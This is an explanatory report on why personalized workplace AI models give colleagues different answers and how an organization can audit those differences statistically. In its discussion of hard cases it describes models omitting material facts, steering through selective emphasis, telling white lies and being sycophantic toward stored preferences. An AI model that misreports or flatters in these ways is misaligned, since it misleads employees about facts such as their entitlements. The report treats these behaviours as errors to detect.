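# Measuring how a personalized AI model's answers differ between colleagues

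## How one model comes to answer colleagues differently

Personalizing a large language model means changing its answers based on what the system knows or infers about the person asking. The main workplace AI products all offer this. Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, and Gemini Enterprise can each carry information about an employee from one conversation into later ones.

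When an employer gives all its staff what appears to be the same personalized AI model, two people on one team can still get different answers to the same question, such as one about parental leave or which encryption standard to use. The answers may differ in their facts, in what the model refuses to do, or in how they interpret company policy. Some of these differences are useful and others are errors. Measuring them starts with knowing how they arise, and most arise before the model starts generating its answer.

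### The prompt

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. The developer sets them in training, and in a deployed product they are normally the same for every user, so nothing that one employee, Ana, types changes the weights that produce her colleague Ben's answers. The model by itself also retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It produces each answer from a prompt, which is all the text that the surrounding software passes to it. The user's question may be a small part of that text. Today's products personalize answers by adding text about the user to the prompt, so the same weights process a different input.

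In simplified form the prompt has three parts, in this order:

prompt = O + P + q

O stands for the organization instructions, standing text that an administrator sets and the system supplies for every member of the organization. P is the profile, meaning everything user-specific that the model receives: memory, custom instructions, role and other stored details. The question is q. The answer y is a random draw from the probabilities that the model M assigns to possible answers, given that prompt:

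y ~ M( · | O, P, q )

The model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so Ana can ask the same question twice and get two different answers.

When Ana and Ben ask the same question, M, O and q are identical and only their profiles, P₁ and P₂, differ. This difference alone can make their answers differ, because every token depends on all the text before it. A sentence about Ana's job can change the opening of her answer, which then changes what follows, including passages unrelated to her job.

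Researchers also study training a small set of extra weights for each user instead. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared this method with putting retrieved history into the prompt. When a user had never mentioned something, the model with extra weights recognized this in 53% of cases, compared with 99% for the model with retrieved history, under the same instruction to admit gaps.

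### The layers of context

Colleagues share their organization's instructions. According to Anthropic's *Set organization instructions*, owners of a Team or Enterprise plan can write up to 3,000 characters of instructions, which the system includes in every message that anyone in the organization sends to Claude. One sample instruction tells the model that "claims" means insurance claims, not legal ones. Another tells it to refer questions about HR policy to the HR department instead of giving specific advice. Each user's own instructions still apply to anything the organization's instructions don't cover.

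GitHub introduced the same kind of layer for its coding product, with the stated aim of "a consistent experience across teams" (*Organization custom instructions now available*, 2025). Not every workplace product seems to have one, though the evidence here is a customer's account rather than OpenAI's. In *ChatGPT Business*, a feature request on OpenAI's community forum, the customer complains that ordinary chats in ChatGPT Business have no equivalent and that each employee controls the nearest substitute, custom instructions.

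Custom instructions are standing text that a user writes once and the system adds to all of that user's conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters for the longer text fields. These instructions can affect more than tone. If an employee writes "I am a tax lawyer, skip the basics", the model may rely on that description of her in every later answer, even when the question isn't about tax. Gemini Enterprise has a more structured version. According to Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*, each user can fill in a short editable form with a preferred name, job title and industry, which the assistant uses to tailor its answers.

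Saved memories are separate short statements about the user that the system keeps until someone removes or replaces them. Microsoft stores Copilot's saved memories in a hidden folder of the user's own Exchange mailbox, along with custom instructions and whatever the system has inferred from past chats. Ana's and Ben's memories are therefore in separate mailboxes, with no common store. Deleting a chat does not delete the saved memories that came from it, and neither does a company rule that erases Copilot chats after three months.

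In ChatGPT Business, too, each memory belongs to one account, and a user cannot pass it to a colleague in the same workspace, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*. The FAQ also states that an employee who joins the workspace may merge a personal account into it, along with that account's memories, which ChatGPT then continues to use and build on. Ben may therefore start his first day with memories from two years of private conversations, while Ana starts with none.

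Colleagues can also differ in whether they have memory turned on. Copilot and Gemini Enterprise turn it on by default. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* says that on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator must make memory available and each person must then turn it on. Some members of a team may therefore have memory on while others don't, possibly without anyone noticing.

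Users write few of these memories deliberately. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT histories that 80 people donated, found that the participants had initiated only 4.1% of the stored memories. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates in ChatGPT and traced 4.64% of them to a direct command from the user; the system had extracted the rest automatically from conversation. Both figures come from ChatGPT, and products differ. Microsoft, for instance, now describes Copilot as asking the user before it saves something that seems important. Still, if most memories form without a request, Ana and Ben probably could not say from recollection how their profiles differ.

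Inferences from chat history are looser than saved memories, which form a fixed list. The system derives details from past conversations and revises them as it goes. OpenAI calls its version "dreaming", a background process that combines many conversations into an up-to-date account of the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new version, dates the first to April 2025, a year after saved memories. Microsoft has been slower to bring the equivalent to workplaces. Its *MC1158329* (2025), a notice to administrators that it has since revised several times, puts the general release of chat-history personalization between mid-September and late October 2026. Copilot also draws on more than chats. itelio's *(Updated) Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot* (2025) reproduces another Microsoft notice, on a feature that stores highlights from a user's emails,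 chats and meetings.

This layer is the hardest to inspect. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it holds about them and, under some answers, a list of the sources that contributed. But OpenAI warns in *Memory in ChatGPT* that the summary can omit details and that the list may not show every factor behind a response. Anyone trying to write down P for a real employee on a given day will usually have to approximate it.

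Ana's answer can also depend on whether she asks inside a project, and which one. A project is a workspace inside the product where a user gathers related chats and files. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that every project in Claude has its own memory, separate from other projects and from chats outside them. ChatGPT offers a similar setting, and its projects have their own instructions and sources.

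The last layer is the documents that the system looks up for the question at hand. When a user submits a prompt to Copilot, the software first searches the organization's mail, files, chats and calendars for relevant material, adds what it finds, and only then sends the enlarged prompt to the model. Microsoft calls this step grounding, and limits the search to what the signed-in user has permission to open. The index behind the search covers the whole organization, but Microsoft filters its results by the same permissions. With D for the retrieved documents, the fuller description is

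y ~ M( · | O, P, D, q )

and D varies from person to person even when P is empty. Suppose Ana, a manager, can open next year's draft travel policy, while Ben can open only the policy in force. Both ask what the company pays for a hotel in Paris. Each may get an accurate summary of a real document, and the two figures may still disagree.

Ben could also get no figure at all. According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*, Copilot may give a more general answer when it finds no relevant source that the user can access. Licences, like permissions, can limit the sources Copilot uses. Searching work data through its Work IQ feature requires an add-on licence, and users who have one can switch the search off with a button above the chat. In ChatGPT Enterprise, each user's existing Google or Microsoft permissions also determine what the connected apps return.

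P and D can also interact. ChatGPT may use remembered details to formulate a web search, so a memory can change which pages the search returns without appearing in the answer. OpenAI gives the harmless example of a restaurant search that uses location and diet. Using location in a search about employment law without telling the user would matter more, though it might well improve the answer.

### From a remark to a memory

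Something an employee says in passing can end up in a prompt weeks later. Vendors publish only parts of the procedure, but research systems follow a common pattern, and *Thinking Ahead* (2026) describes its own design in detail. Every few sessions, a language model reads the recent conversations and extracts short, self-contained statements of demographic details, preferences, plans and past events. It then checks them against the existing store, adding new statements and updating old ones where needed. Once 50 new statements have built up, the model merges those that are close in both meaning and time. When the user asks a question, the software converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds the stored statements with the nearest embeddings to the prompt.

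Commercial products show parts of the same sequence. In Google Cloud's own example, a user of Gemini Enterprise asks it to remember that Roberto Moreno should review all new proposals for Project Walby. The system confirms and stores a sentence to that effect, with Moreno's email address in place of his name. When the user later asks to see the saved memories, the wording has changed slightly, so that proposals should be "sent to" Moreno for review. This change is trivial, but it shows that the saved text is a paraphrase, and a paraphrase of a hurried remark can lose the conditions that came with it.

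Suppose this user is Ana, and some weeks later she asks how to get a Project Walby proposal approved. Her question resembles the stored sentence, so the software adds that sentence to her prompt, and the model names Moreno in its answer. Ben, who never made the remark, asks the same question and gets whatever the project documents contain, or general advice about approvals. If Moreno has changed jobs since Ana's remark, Ana's answer is out of date and Ben's is better.

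AI assistants store only some of what users tell them. Copilot, for example, does not retain a request for Python code, since a one-off task reveals no lasting preference (Microsoft, 2025). By default, Claude does not store information about health, religion, politics and similar subjects. Users often don't need to ask for something to be remembered. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, and the new date is already in place in the next conversation. Because a model selects what to store, two employees who make the same remark may end up with different memories.

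Products also differ in how much stored information about the user they give the model. OpenAI says that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when the context is likely to help. An older version of Claude's memory, which Anthropic now labels legacy, rewrote one summary of the user every 24 hours and supplied it to every new conversation outside projects. With a design like that, the model receives the summary even when it is irrelevant to the question. Selective retrieval can avoid this, but the system may misjudge when the history is relevant.

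OpenAI has published pairs of answers that show how much memory can change ChatGPT's responses. When asked what to buy for automatic flash control in underwater photography, ChatGPT without memory gave a checklist and left the user to work out which camera, housing and flash fit together. With memory, it named the user's Sony camera and recommended a specific part. OpenAI chose these examples and gave one answer for each version, so they cannot show how often memory helps. It also published a failure, in which a user back home from Singapore asked for takeout that was still open and the model, relying on an outdated memory, suggested all-night places in Singapore. The newer system is supposed to prevent this by rewriting "You're going to Singapore in July" once the trip is over.

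### When the model itself differs

So far M has been the same for everyone, but in an actual workplace it may differ between colleagues. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise have been able to set the default model and reasoning level for new chats. The reasoning level controls how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. Administrators can also override the default for particular roles and restrict some models to certain roles. If Ana is in engineering and Ben is in sales, the same question may therefore go to models with different weights.

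According to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*, administrators can also select a setting named "User's last choice", which opens a new chat with the available model the person used most recently. Suppose Ben switched to a faster model last week to tidy up some meeting notes. His question about a contract today goes to that model unless he changes it, while Ana's goes to a slower and perhaps more careful one. Neither prompt includes anything about Ben or Ana personally, but anyone comparing the answers without recording the model would attribute the difference to memory. The same workspace settings let administrators grant OpenAI's newer form of memory by role, so model and memory can vary together, which makes their effects harder to separate.

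An employee can keep the model from using most of her profile for one conversation. Microsoft offers a temporary chat in Copilot that neither uses nor stores personalized information. ChatGPT's temporary chat has an "Unpersonalized" option that leaves out memories, custom instructions and plugins, though OpenAI may still use limited context in rare, high-risk safety situations. If Ana and Ben both ask their question this way and the answers still differ, the cause may be the model, the reasoning level, the documents each can open, or the random sampling of tokens.

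## Which differences between answers are legitimate

Divergence is a difference in substance between the answers that different users get to the same question. It is not always an error, because two colleagues can get different answers that are both right. An organization therefore needs a standard for telling when divergence is an error.

An invented company has a head office and a branch in Lisbon. Head-office staff get 20 weeks of parental leave once they have worked there for 12 months, and 8 weeks before that. In Lisbon the figures are 24 and 10. Part-time staff get as many weeks as full-time staff, but less money because everyone on leave receives their normal pay. Anyone who applies less than 12 weeks before the leave starts loses four weeks' pay. Sex and seniority make no difference, and the example ignores national law.

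Three employees ask the company's AI model, "How much parental leave do I get?" Ana is a full-time manager who has been at head office for six years. Marta has worked three days a week as an analyst in Lisbon for three years. Tom, an engineer at head office, joined four months ago. The correct answers are 20 weeks for Ana, 24 for Marta and 8 for Tom. If all three got the answer "20 weeks", it would be wrong for Marta and Tom.

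### Three kinds of question

An invariant question has the same correct answer no matter who asks it. "How much leave do new staff in Lisbon get?" is invariant, because the answer is 10 weeks whether Ana or Tom asks. A role-dependent question, such as "How much parental leave do I get?", has a correct answer that depends on a stated fact about the asker, such as contract type or country.

"Should I take my leave all at once?" is a question of taste or judgment. It has no single correct answer, and good advice might draw on what Ana has told the model about her partner's job. But the advice will also contain facts that don't depend on her preferences, such as the application deadline of 12 weeks.

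*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI systems with memory, similarly treats stored preferences as useful for recommendations and advice, but not as evidence about facts. For example, a user's liking for a city isn't evidence that it is a country's capital. It also limits how far a preference extends, so a user who likes concise writing should still get a team report with all the required detail.

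Role-dependent questions are easy to misclassify. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) wanted only questions whose answers are the same for everyone, so they kept a question only if a trained classifier and a language model both labeled it objective. This removed 19.1% of the questions in a biomedical set and 1.4% in a trivia set. The leave question would probably pass such a filter because its answer, 20 weeks, is a fact, even though that answer depends on the asker. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) has the same gap, since its criteria class any request for factual information as one that a model cannot personalize. An organization that sorts its questions only into facts and opinions may count Marta's correct answer as an error.

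### Treating like cases alike

The standard for judging these answers is the principle of treating like cases alike, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) credits to Aristotle. When two people have equal status in a relevant respect, others must treat them equally in that respect. OpenAI (2025) includes a version of this principle in the October 2025 text of the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. The model should consider relevant context, ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar situations. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a score out of five for a geometry proof by a student named Mike, then submits the identical proof under the name Maria. Giving Mike a 5 and Maria a 4.5 breaks the rule. In OpenAI's own tests, its models' overall compliance with the spec ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

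The principle has a well-known weakness, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Any two people are alike in some ways and different in others, so the principle is an "empty form" until someone establishes which resemblances matter. A law would be unjust if it treated red-haired murderers differently from other murderers, or if it treated the insane the same as the sane, but the principle alone doesn't establish that insanity is relevant and hair color isn't.

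Aristotle's proportional equality doesn't remove the difficulty. It allows unequal shares if they are in proportion to some relevant quantity. Marta works three-fifths of full-time hours, and the company gives her three-fifths of a full-time salary while she is on leave. A model could apply the same fraction to the length of her leave and answer 14.4 weeks instead of 24. Both calculations are proportional, and only the company's policy shows that hours affect pay but not the length of leave.

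The law professor Peter Westen took the objection further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that people need outside values to determine who is alike before they can apply the principle, and that once they have those values the principle is superfluous. In the leave case, the policy alone gives Ana 20 weeks, so nobody needs to check a colleague's answer to know what hers should be. A published reply, *In Defense of Equality*, accepted that equality is insufficient by itself but argued that it still has meaning, because no other concept conveys that different treatment matters.

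Comparing colleagues' answers also lets an auditor find errors without knowing the correct answers. Suppose Ben has worked full-time in head-office sales for six years, and the model tells him 16 weeks and Ana 20. The two are alike in every respect that the policy recognizes, so at least one answer is wrong. This method helps when an organization has hundreds of policies and no list of correct answers, but it can't detect an error that both answers share.

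According to Hart, when someone applies an existing rule, the rule itself determines which differences are relevant, but not whether the rule is fair. Ana may think it unjust that Lisbon staff get four more weeks, but that is a complaint about the company's policy, and a model that reports both figures correctly has made no mistake.

### The test

The test has two steps. Before looking at any answers, someone lists the facts about the asker that may change the substance of the correct answer. Then the substance must stay the same when anything else about the asker changes. If F(q) is the list for question q, y₁ and y₂ are the answers that two users receive, and S(y) is the substance of an answer, then

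if f₁ = f₂ for every fact f in F(q), then S(y₁) = S(y₂)

For an invariant question, the list of facts that may change the answer is empty, so everyone must get the same answer in substance. For the leave question, the list contains place of employment, length of service and contracted hours. When colleagues differ on a listed fact, the substance of their answers may differ too, but only in the way the policy provides. Marta's hours are on the list, but an answer of 14.4 weeks for her still fails because the policy does not provide for that difference.

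Other errors come from facts that are not on the list. The model might tell Ana she gets 26 weeks because managers often have better benefits. It might assume Ben is a man and offer him two weeks of "paternity leave", which many employers offer but this one doesn't. These answers are wrong regardless of the cause, and a single wrong answer may be due to chance rather than the profile.

Sometimes nobody can tell from the conversation whether Tom's answer is right. Suppose his profile contains only the words "new engineer", and the model assumes that he has worked there for less than a year and answers "8 weeks". Someone who moved into engineering last month after five years in customer support is also a new engineer, but is entitled to 20 weeks. Tom's start date would settle which number is right, but the model's guess would be a fault even if it were correct, because it could mislead the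 next new engineer. An auditor therefore needs a verdict for unsupported answers, separate from correct and incorrect ones.

Under OpenAI's spec, the model should weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. In one example, a user asks for the Giants' roster, and the model may use a memory to choose the San Francisco baseball team over the New York football team. A wrong guess there wastes a few seconds of the user's time, whereas a wrong leave figure could upset a family's plans for the year. The model could ask Tom when he joined, or avoid the extra exchange by answering "8 weeks in your first year at head office, 20 after that".

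Models sometimes make unsupported guesses about people. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model extract facts about users from conversations and asked human annotators to check them. The researchers then used another model to sort the reasons for 1,225 "uncertain" verdicts. In 53.9% of them, the extracting model had generalized too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another 16.1%, it had mistaken details of the task for facts about the user, for example by inferring five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter.

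Drawing up the list takes judgment when no written policy settles it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, check whether removing a fact about the user would change the information needed to answer. Their system uses a language model to apply this check, then deletes the irrelevant facts from the question before answering. In 500 cases the researchers inspected by hand, the rewritten questions agreed with human judgment 98.8% of the time. Workplace questions are probably harder to sort, since these cases came from a general-knowledge test with short descriptions of the user added. In one mistake, the system kept "I am a full-time worker" in a question about whether Americans have been working longer hours. Full-time status is irrelevant to that question but belongs on the list for Ana's leave, so each question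 needs its own list.

People should list the traits that may legitimately affect an answer, because models select too many. Zhang, Liu and August had three people and five models choose which of a user's traits should affect the answer to a given prompt. Each person chose about 20% of the traits, while the models chose 40–60%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.43 between people and 0.30 between people and models. These choices covered any effect on the answer, including its style, so a list limited to substance should be even shorter.

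Since even people agree only moderately, the organization needs a rule for doubtful facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one, the presumption of equality, under which anyone who wants an unequal distribution has to justify it. By this rule, a fact stays off the list until someone gives a good reason to include it.

### Style, emphasis, omission, substance and willingness

The test applies to substance, but answers also differ in other ways, some of which can change what an employee ends up believing. In the table, every listed fact is still the same for Ana and Ben.

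| Difference | Example | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Ana gets one sentence and Ben gets bullet points. | Yes |
| Emphasis | Ana's answer opens with arranging cover, Ben's with pay. | Yes, if both would draw the same conclusions |
| Omission | Ben's answer leaves out the 12-week deadline. | Only if the missing fact could not affect him |
| Substance | Ana's answer is 20 weeks and Ben's is 16. | No |
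| Willingness to answer | Ana gets a figure, while the model sends Ben to HR. | No, unless he lacks access to the policy |

On other subjects, safety can also justify refusing one user but answering another, for instance when someone with an eating disorder asks for fasting advice.

### Hard cases

Suppose Ben's custom instructions ask for short, simple answers, and the model tells him, "You get 20 weeks." This is true, but it leaves out the deadline, so he may lose four weeks' pay. OpenAI's spec counts deliberately withholding information that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" as lying by omission. An auditor can rarely establish whether an omission was deliberate, but can ask whether the missing information would change what Ben does. The model can leave out the rule for first-year staff because Ben has been there for six years, but it should mention the deadline,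 which would affect what he does. Even a short answer has room for it, since "20 weeks, if you apply 12 weeks ahead" is only eight words.

Ben's answer could pass a check that covers only accuracy. Akpinar and colleagues score a response's correctness separately from the complexity of its language and from whether it acknowledges limitations, which makes a dropped caveat easier to find.

Instructions about style can also affect the quality of answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues told a model to adapt only the presentation for a reader with a high-school education or a PhD. Compared with giving no such instruction, this widened the gap in answer quality between the two readers on a test of factual accuracy and on one that rewards complete answers to ambiguous questions. Their alternative is to write one neutral answer, restyle it, check whether the meaning has changed, and use the neutral version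 if it has. This kept the gap small while still adjusting the reading level.

An answer can mislead through its selection of facts even if every fact is true. Suppose Ana and Ben both ask whether taking the full leave harms people's careers. The model has stored that Ana wants a promotion and that Ben is exhausted, so it tells Ana about slower advancement and Ben about better health. Both answers could be accurate. The criteria in *SynthesizeMe!* allow answers to open-ended questions to differ in emphasis, so an account of a historical event could focus on cultural impact or military strategy. But OpenAI's spec lists selective emphasis among the ways a model might steer a user, and Ana's question is less open than the historical one because it is about what the evidence shows. An auditor could give each answer to a different reader who has seen nothing else, then ask both readers whether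 taking the full leave harms people's careers. If the reader of Ana's answer says yes and the reader of Ben's says no, the selection has changed the substance.

Giving an expert more detail is usually harmless. A payroll specialist who asks about pay during leave might get the full formula, while Tom gets "your normal pay". The difference becomes an error if the omitted detail makes the short answer wrong. If the formula leaves out bonuses and Tom earns a large one, he needs to know that too. The specialist must also actually be an expert, and a model may get that wrong if it infers people's careers from fictional cover letters.

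Suppose Ben's custom instructions include "please spare me bad news". He has applied ten weeks ahead, so he will lose four weeks' pay, and he asks the model whether his leave is in order. The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) permitted white lies that were necessary to be a good conversational partner, though it ruled out assuring a user who had cheated on his girlfriend that she would forgive him. The October version forbids all white lies, but it lets a user override the rule against omissions with an explicit instruction.

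Ben's instruction is explicit but very general, and he wrote it without knowing what it would hide from him. He could keep his pay by starting his leave two weeks later, but he will only do that if someone tells him. The answer can open with the remedy to respect his wish, but it should still include the problem.

### How much users may choose

Akpinar et al. argue that a model may adapt its phrasing and complexity to the user but should keep the factual content the same. The main reason for this is that people can't object to an omission they don't know about. Colleagues also act on each other's information. If an employee misunderstands his leave, his manager may plan cover for the wrong weeks.

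The permissive view starts from the user's autonomy. Under the February text of OpenAI's spec, users should have as much freedom to customize the tool to their needs as is safe and feasible. Adults choose partisan newspapers and ask friends for encouragement instead of criticism. Similarly, an employee who requests only the arguments for a plan knows that arguments against it exist. Refusing the request would be paternalistic and would make the model less useful for preparing a debate or a sales pitch.

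Much of the disagreement is about whether the user made the choice. With memory, the user often didn't, because ChatGPT forms most memories without being asked. A preference that the system inferred from an offhand complaint is weak evidence that Ben wants fewer facts about his leave.

Users may also lose little under the strict view. In a study by Zhang, Liu and August, raters judged 54.6% of personalized answers to be no better than generic ones. But the raters were judging on behalf of other users, who might have valued the personalization more.

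For workplace facts, then, a stored preference should affect only how the answer is delivered. Ben can still get a one-sided answer by asking for it in the question itself. He and Ana would then be asking different questions, so their answers need not match.

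## Telling personalization apart from random variation

If the model answers "20 weeks" when Ana asks how much parental leave she gets and "16 weeks" when Ben asks, at least one answer is wrong, but Ben's profile may not have caused the error. The model's answers vary randomly, so Ana might also have got "16 weeks" if she had asked a minute later. Testing whether the profiles affect the answer requires asking the question repeatedly with each profile, then checking whether the answers differ more between the two profiles than within each one.

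### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

Most of the randomness is deliberate, since the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly those probabilities favor the likeliest tokens. If the model gives a token the score z, the token's probability is proportional to

e^(z/T)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on a few tokens. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

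Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

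The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is higher, and the rest of the text depends on that choice. Ana's answer can therefore vary with how busy the service is. When Thinking Machines rewrote the code so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten code took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

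Even this would not settle the question about Ana and Ben. Each would get one fixed answer, but their prompts differ, and even a comma in Ben's custom instructions could determine which answer he gets. To learn whether Ben's answer reflects anything about him, an auditor would have to reword the profiles slightly instead of rerunning them unchanged.

Longer tasks give random variation more chances to change the outcome. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) tested AI agents that operate websites, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. In the three full comparisons, repeating a run changed the outcome of 12–14% of tasks. The average success rate moved by at most about two percentage points, because newly solved tasks nearly offset newly failed ones. A stable average can therefore hide changes in many individual answers.

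Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, shows how easily random variation can look like an effect of memory. The study ran a small coding agent twice on 48 tasks with no memory, and nine tasks switched between solved and unsolved. When reminded of its own latest finding, the agent solved 29 of the 48, compared with 25 in the first run without reminders. On 50 other tasks, it solved fewer with reminders (18) than without (23). Five of the original tasks had seemed to need the reminder, but the agent solved all five in its second run without reminders. This memory contained nothing about a user, but anyone who compares one personalized answer with one unpersonalized answer could make the same mistake.

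### Divergence above the noise floor

As a measured quantity, divergence is disagreement between users minus disagreement within users:

D = B − W

B is how often two answers disagree when they come from different users' profiles. W, the noise floor, is how often they disagree when they come from the same profile.

Suppose four colleagues ask whether staff can carry unused vacation into next year, and the company has one rule for everyone. The chance of a "yes" is 0.9 for Ana, 0.9 for Ben, 0.5 for Marta and 0.1 for Tom. If a colleague's chance is p, two runs for that colleague give different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 0.18 for Ana, Ben and Tom and 0.50 for Marta, so W, the average over the four colleagues, is 0.26.

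For two colleagues with chances p and r, the probability of disagreement is p(1 − r) + r(1 − p). There are six pairs:

| Pair | Chances of "yes" | Disagreement | Squared difference in chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Ana and Marta | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Ben and Marta | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Ana and Tom | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Ben and Tom | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
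| Marta and Tom | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.553 | 0.293 |

B is about 55% and W is 26%, so D is about 29 percentage points. This equals the average squared difference between the colleagues' chances, in the last column, and the match is no coincidence. For any pair, subtracting the average of the two colleagues' own disagreement rates gives

p(1 − r) + r(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] = p² + r² − 2pr = (p − r)²

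Every colleague appears in the same number of pairs, so averaging over the pairs turns the subtracted part into W.

D is zero only when everyone has the same chance of giving each answer. Ana and Ben disagree 18% of the time, but their D is zero because their profiles contribute nothing to that disagreement. Because D squares the difference between colleagues' chances, it can be small even when the difference is noticeable. If two colleagues' chances differ by ten percentage points, D is only one point.

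The noise floor must include both users' reruns. Marta's answers differ from Ana's half the time, but they also differ from each other half the time when her prompt is rerun, so comparing those two figures would make it seem that the users' profiles have no effect. The right figure to subtract from the 50% disagreement between users is 34%, the average of Marta's 50% and Ana's 18%. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) takes the noise floor from the original prompt alone. If Marta's prompt were the original and the auditor scored answers only as same or different, this method would miss any change in the chance of "yes".

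Rauba and colleagues offer a more useful answer to small samples, the permutation test. The auditor pools Ana's and Ben's answers, splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates the difference. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. With one answer each, the test cannot detect a difference, because swapping the two answers leaves the result unchanged. Suppose that Ana always gets "yes" and Ben always gets "no". With three runs each, 2 of the 20 possible splits separate the answers just as completely, which is 10%. With four runs each, it is 2 of 70, or about 3%, so even completely opposed answers need four runs per person to pass the usual 5% threshold. An auditor who tests 100 questions at that threshold should expect about five false alarms if the profiles have no effect, and Rauba and colleagues recommend a stricter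 threshold when testing many questions.

The way auditors estimate divergence can also make it appear where none exists. Suppose two colleagues each have a 0.5 chance of getting "yes", and the auditor runs each profile five times and squares the difference between the observed shares. The expected result is 0.10, even though the true divergence is zero. Counting disagreements between separate runs, as in the definitions of B and W, avoids this error. The resulting estimate will sometimes be slightly negative by chance, which is harmless.

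In published comparisons, results often vary a lot even when the user stays the same. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) used language models to simulate the users who talked to the models under test. The verdicts agreed 79.1% of the time when the same simulated user repeated a conversation, and about 73% of the time when the simulated users differed. Verdicts therefore differed between simulated users about 27% of the time, but only about six percentage points of that came from changing which model played the user.

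Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), of the company Unusual, found a larger effect in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*. They asked models for the best products in a category, using ten personas such as a solo founder and a corporate vice president. They measured the overlap between two lists of brands with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of brands in both lists divided by the number in either. For GPT-5.4-mini at low reasoning effort, the overlap was 0.47 for the same persona and 0.35 for different personas. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 0.42 and 0.22. Subtracting the overlaps from 1 gives GPT-5.4-mini a B of 0.65 and a W of 0.53, so about four-fifths of the disagreement between personas would have occurred even with the same persona.

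The same-persona lists each came from five runs, while the lists for different personas each came from ten. Smaller samples usually overlap less, so the estimate of random variation is probably too high, and the persona's true effect may be larger than measured. That effect may be appropriate, since a founder and a vice president may need different software.

More runs also make small effects easier to detect, especially when every profile gets the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that each solve about half of a set of 164 programming problems. If an evaluator runs each model once and treats their scores as independent, the gap between them must be at least about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many runs reduces that threshold to 2–4 points. The same calculation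 applies to one model with two profiles.

Everything except the profile must stay the same between runs, including the model version. In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026), a prompt with a fuller record of past conversations scored 4.0 points higher than a shorter one. But the study ran each prompt only once, so it had no estimate of random variation, and the provider could have changed the model between the two runs.

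The reruns should also use the product that employees use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that results obtained through an API, the interface for programmers, may not hold in the chat product. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared the clinical concepts that GPT-5.3 added to health answers in the API and in the chat product. The overlap was 0.615 between the two interfaces and 0.653 within each. An auditor who ran Ana's profile in the app and Ben's through the API would mistake this small difference for an effect of the profile. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) avoided the API by asking people to paste in answers from their own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. This method also captures profiles that no researcher could reconstruct.

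### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Research on human judgment has names for different forms of divergence. *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the 2021 book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, describes criminal cases in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. It divides such variation into three types. Level noise means that one judge is harsher than another on average. Pattern noise means that judges rank the cases differently, for instance because one is generally lenient but severe with repeat offenders. Occasion noise means that the same judge decides differently from one day to the next.

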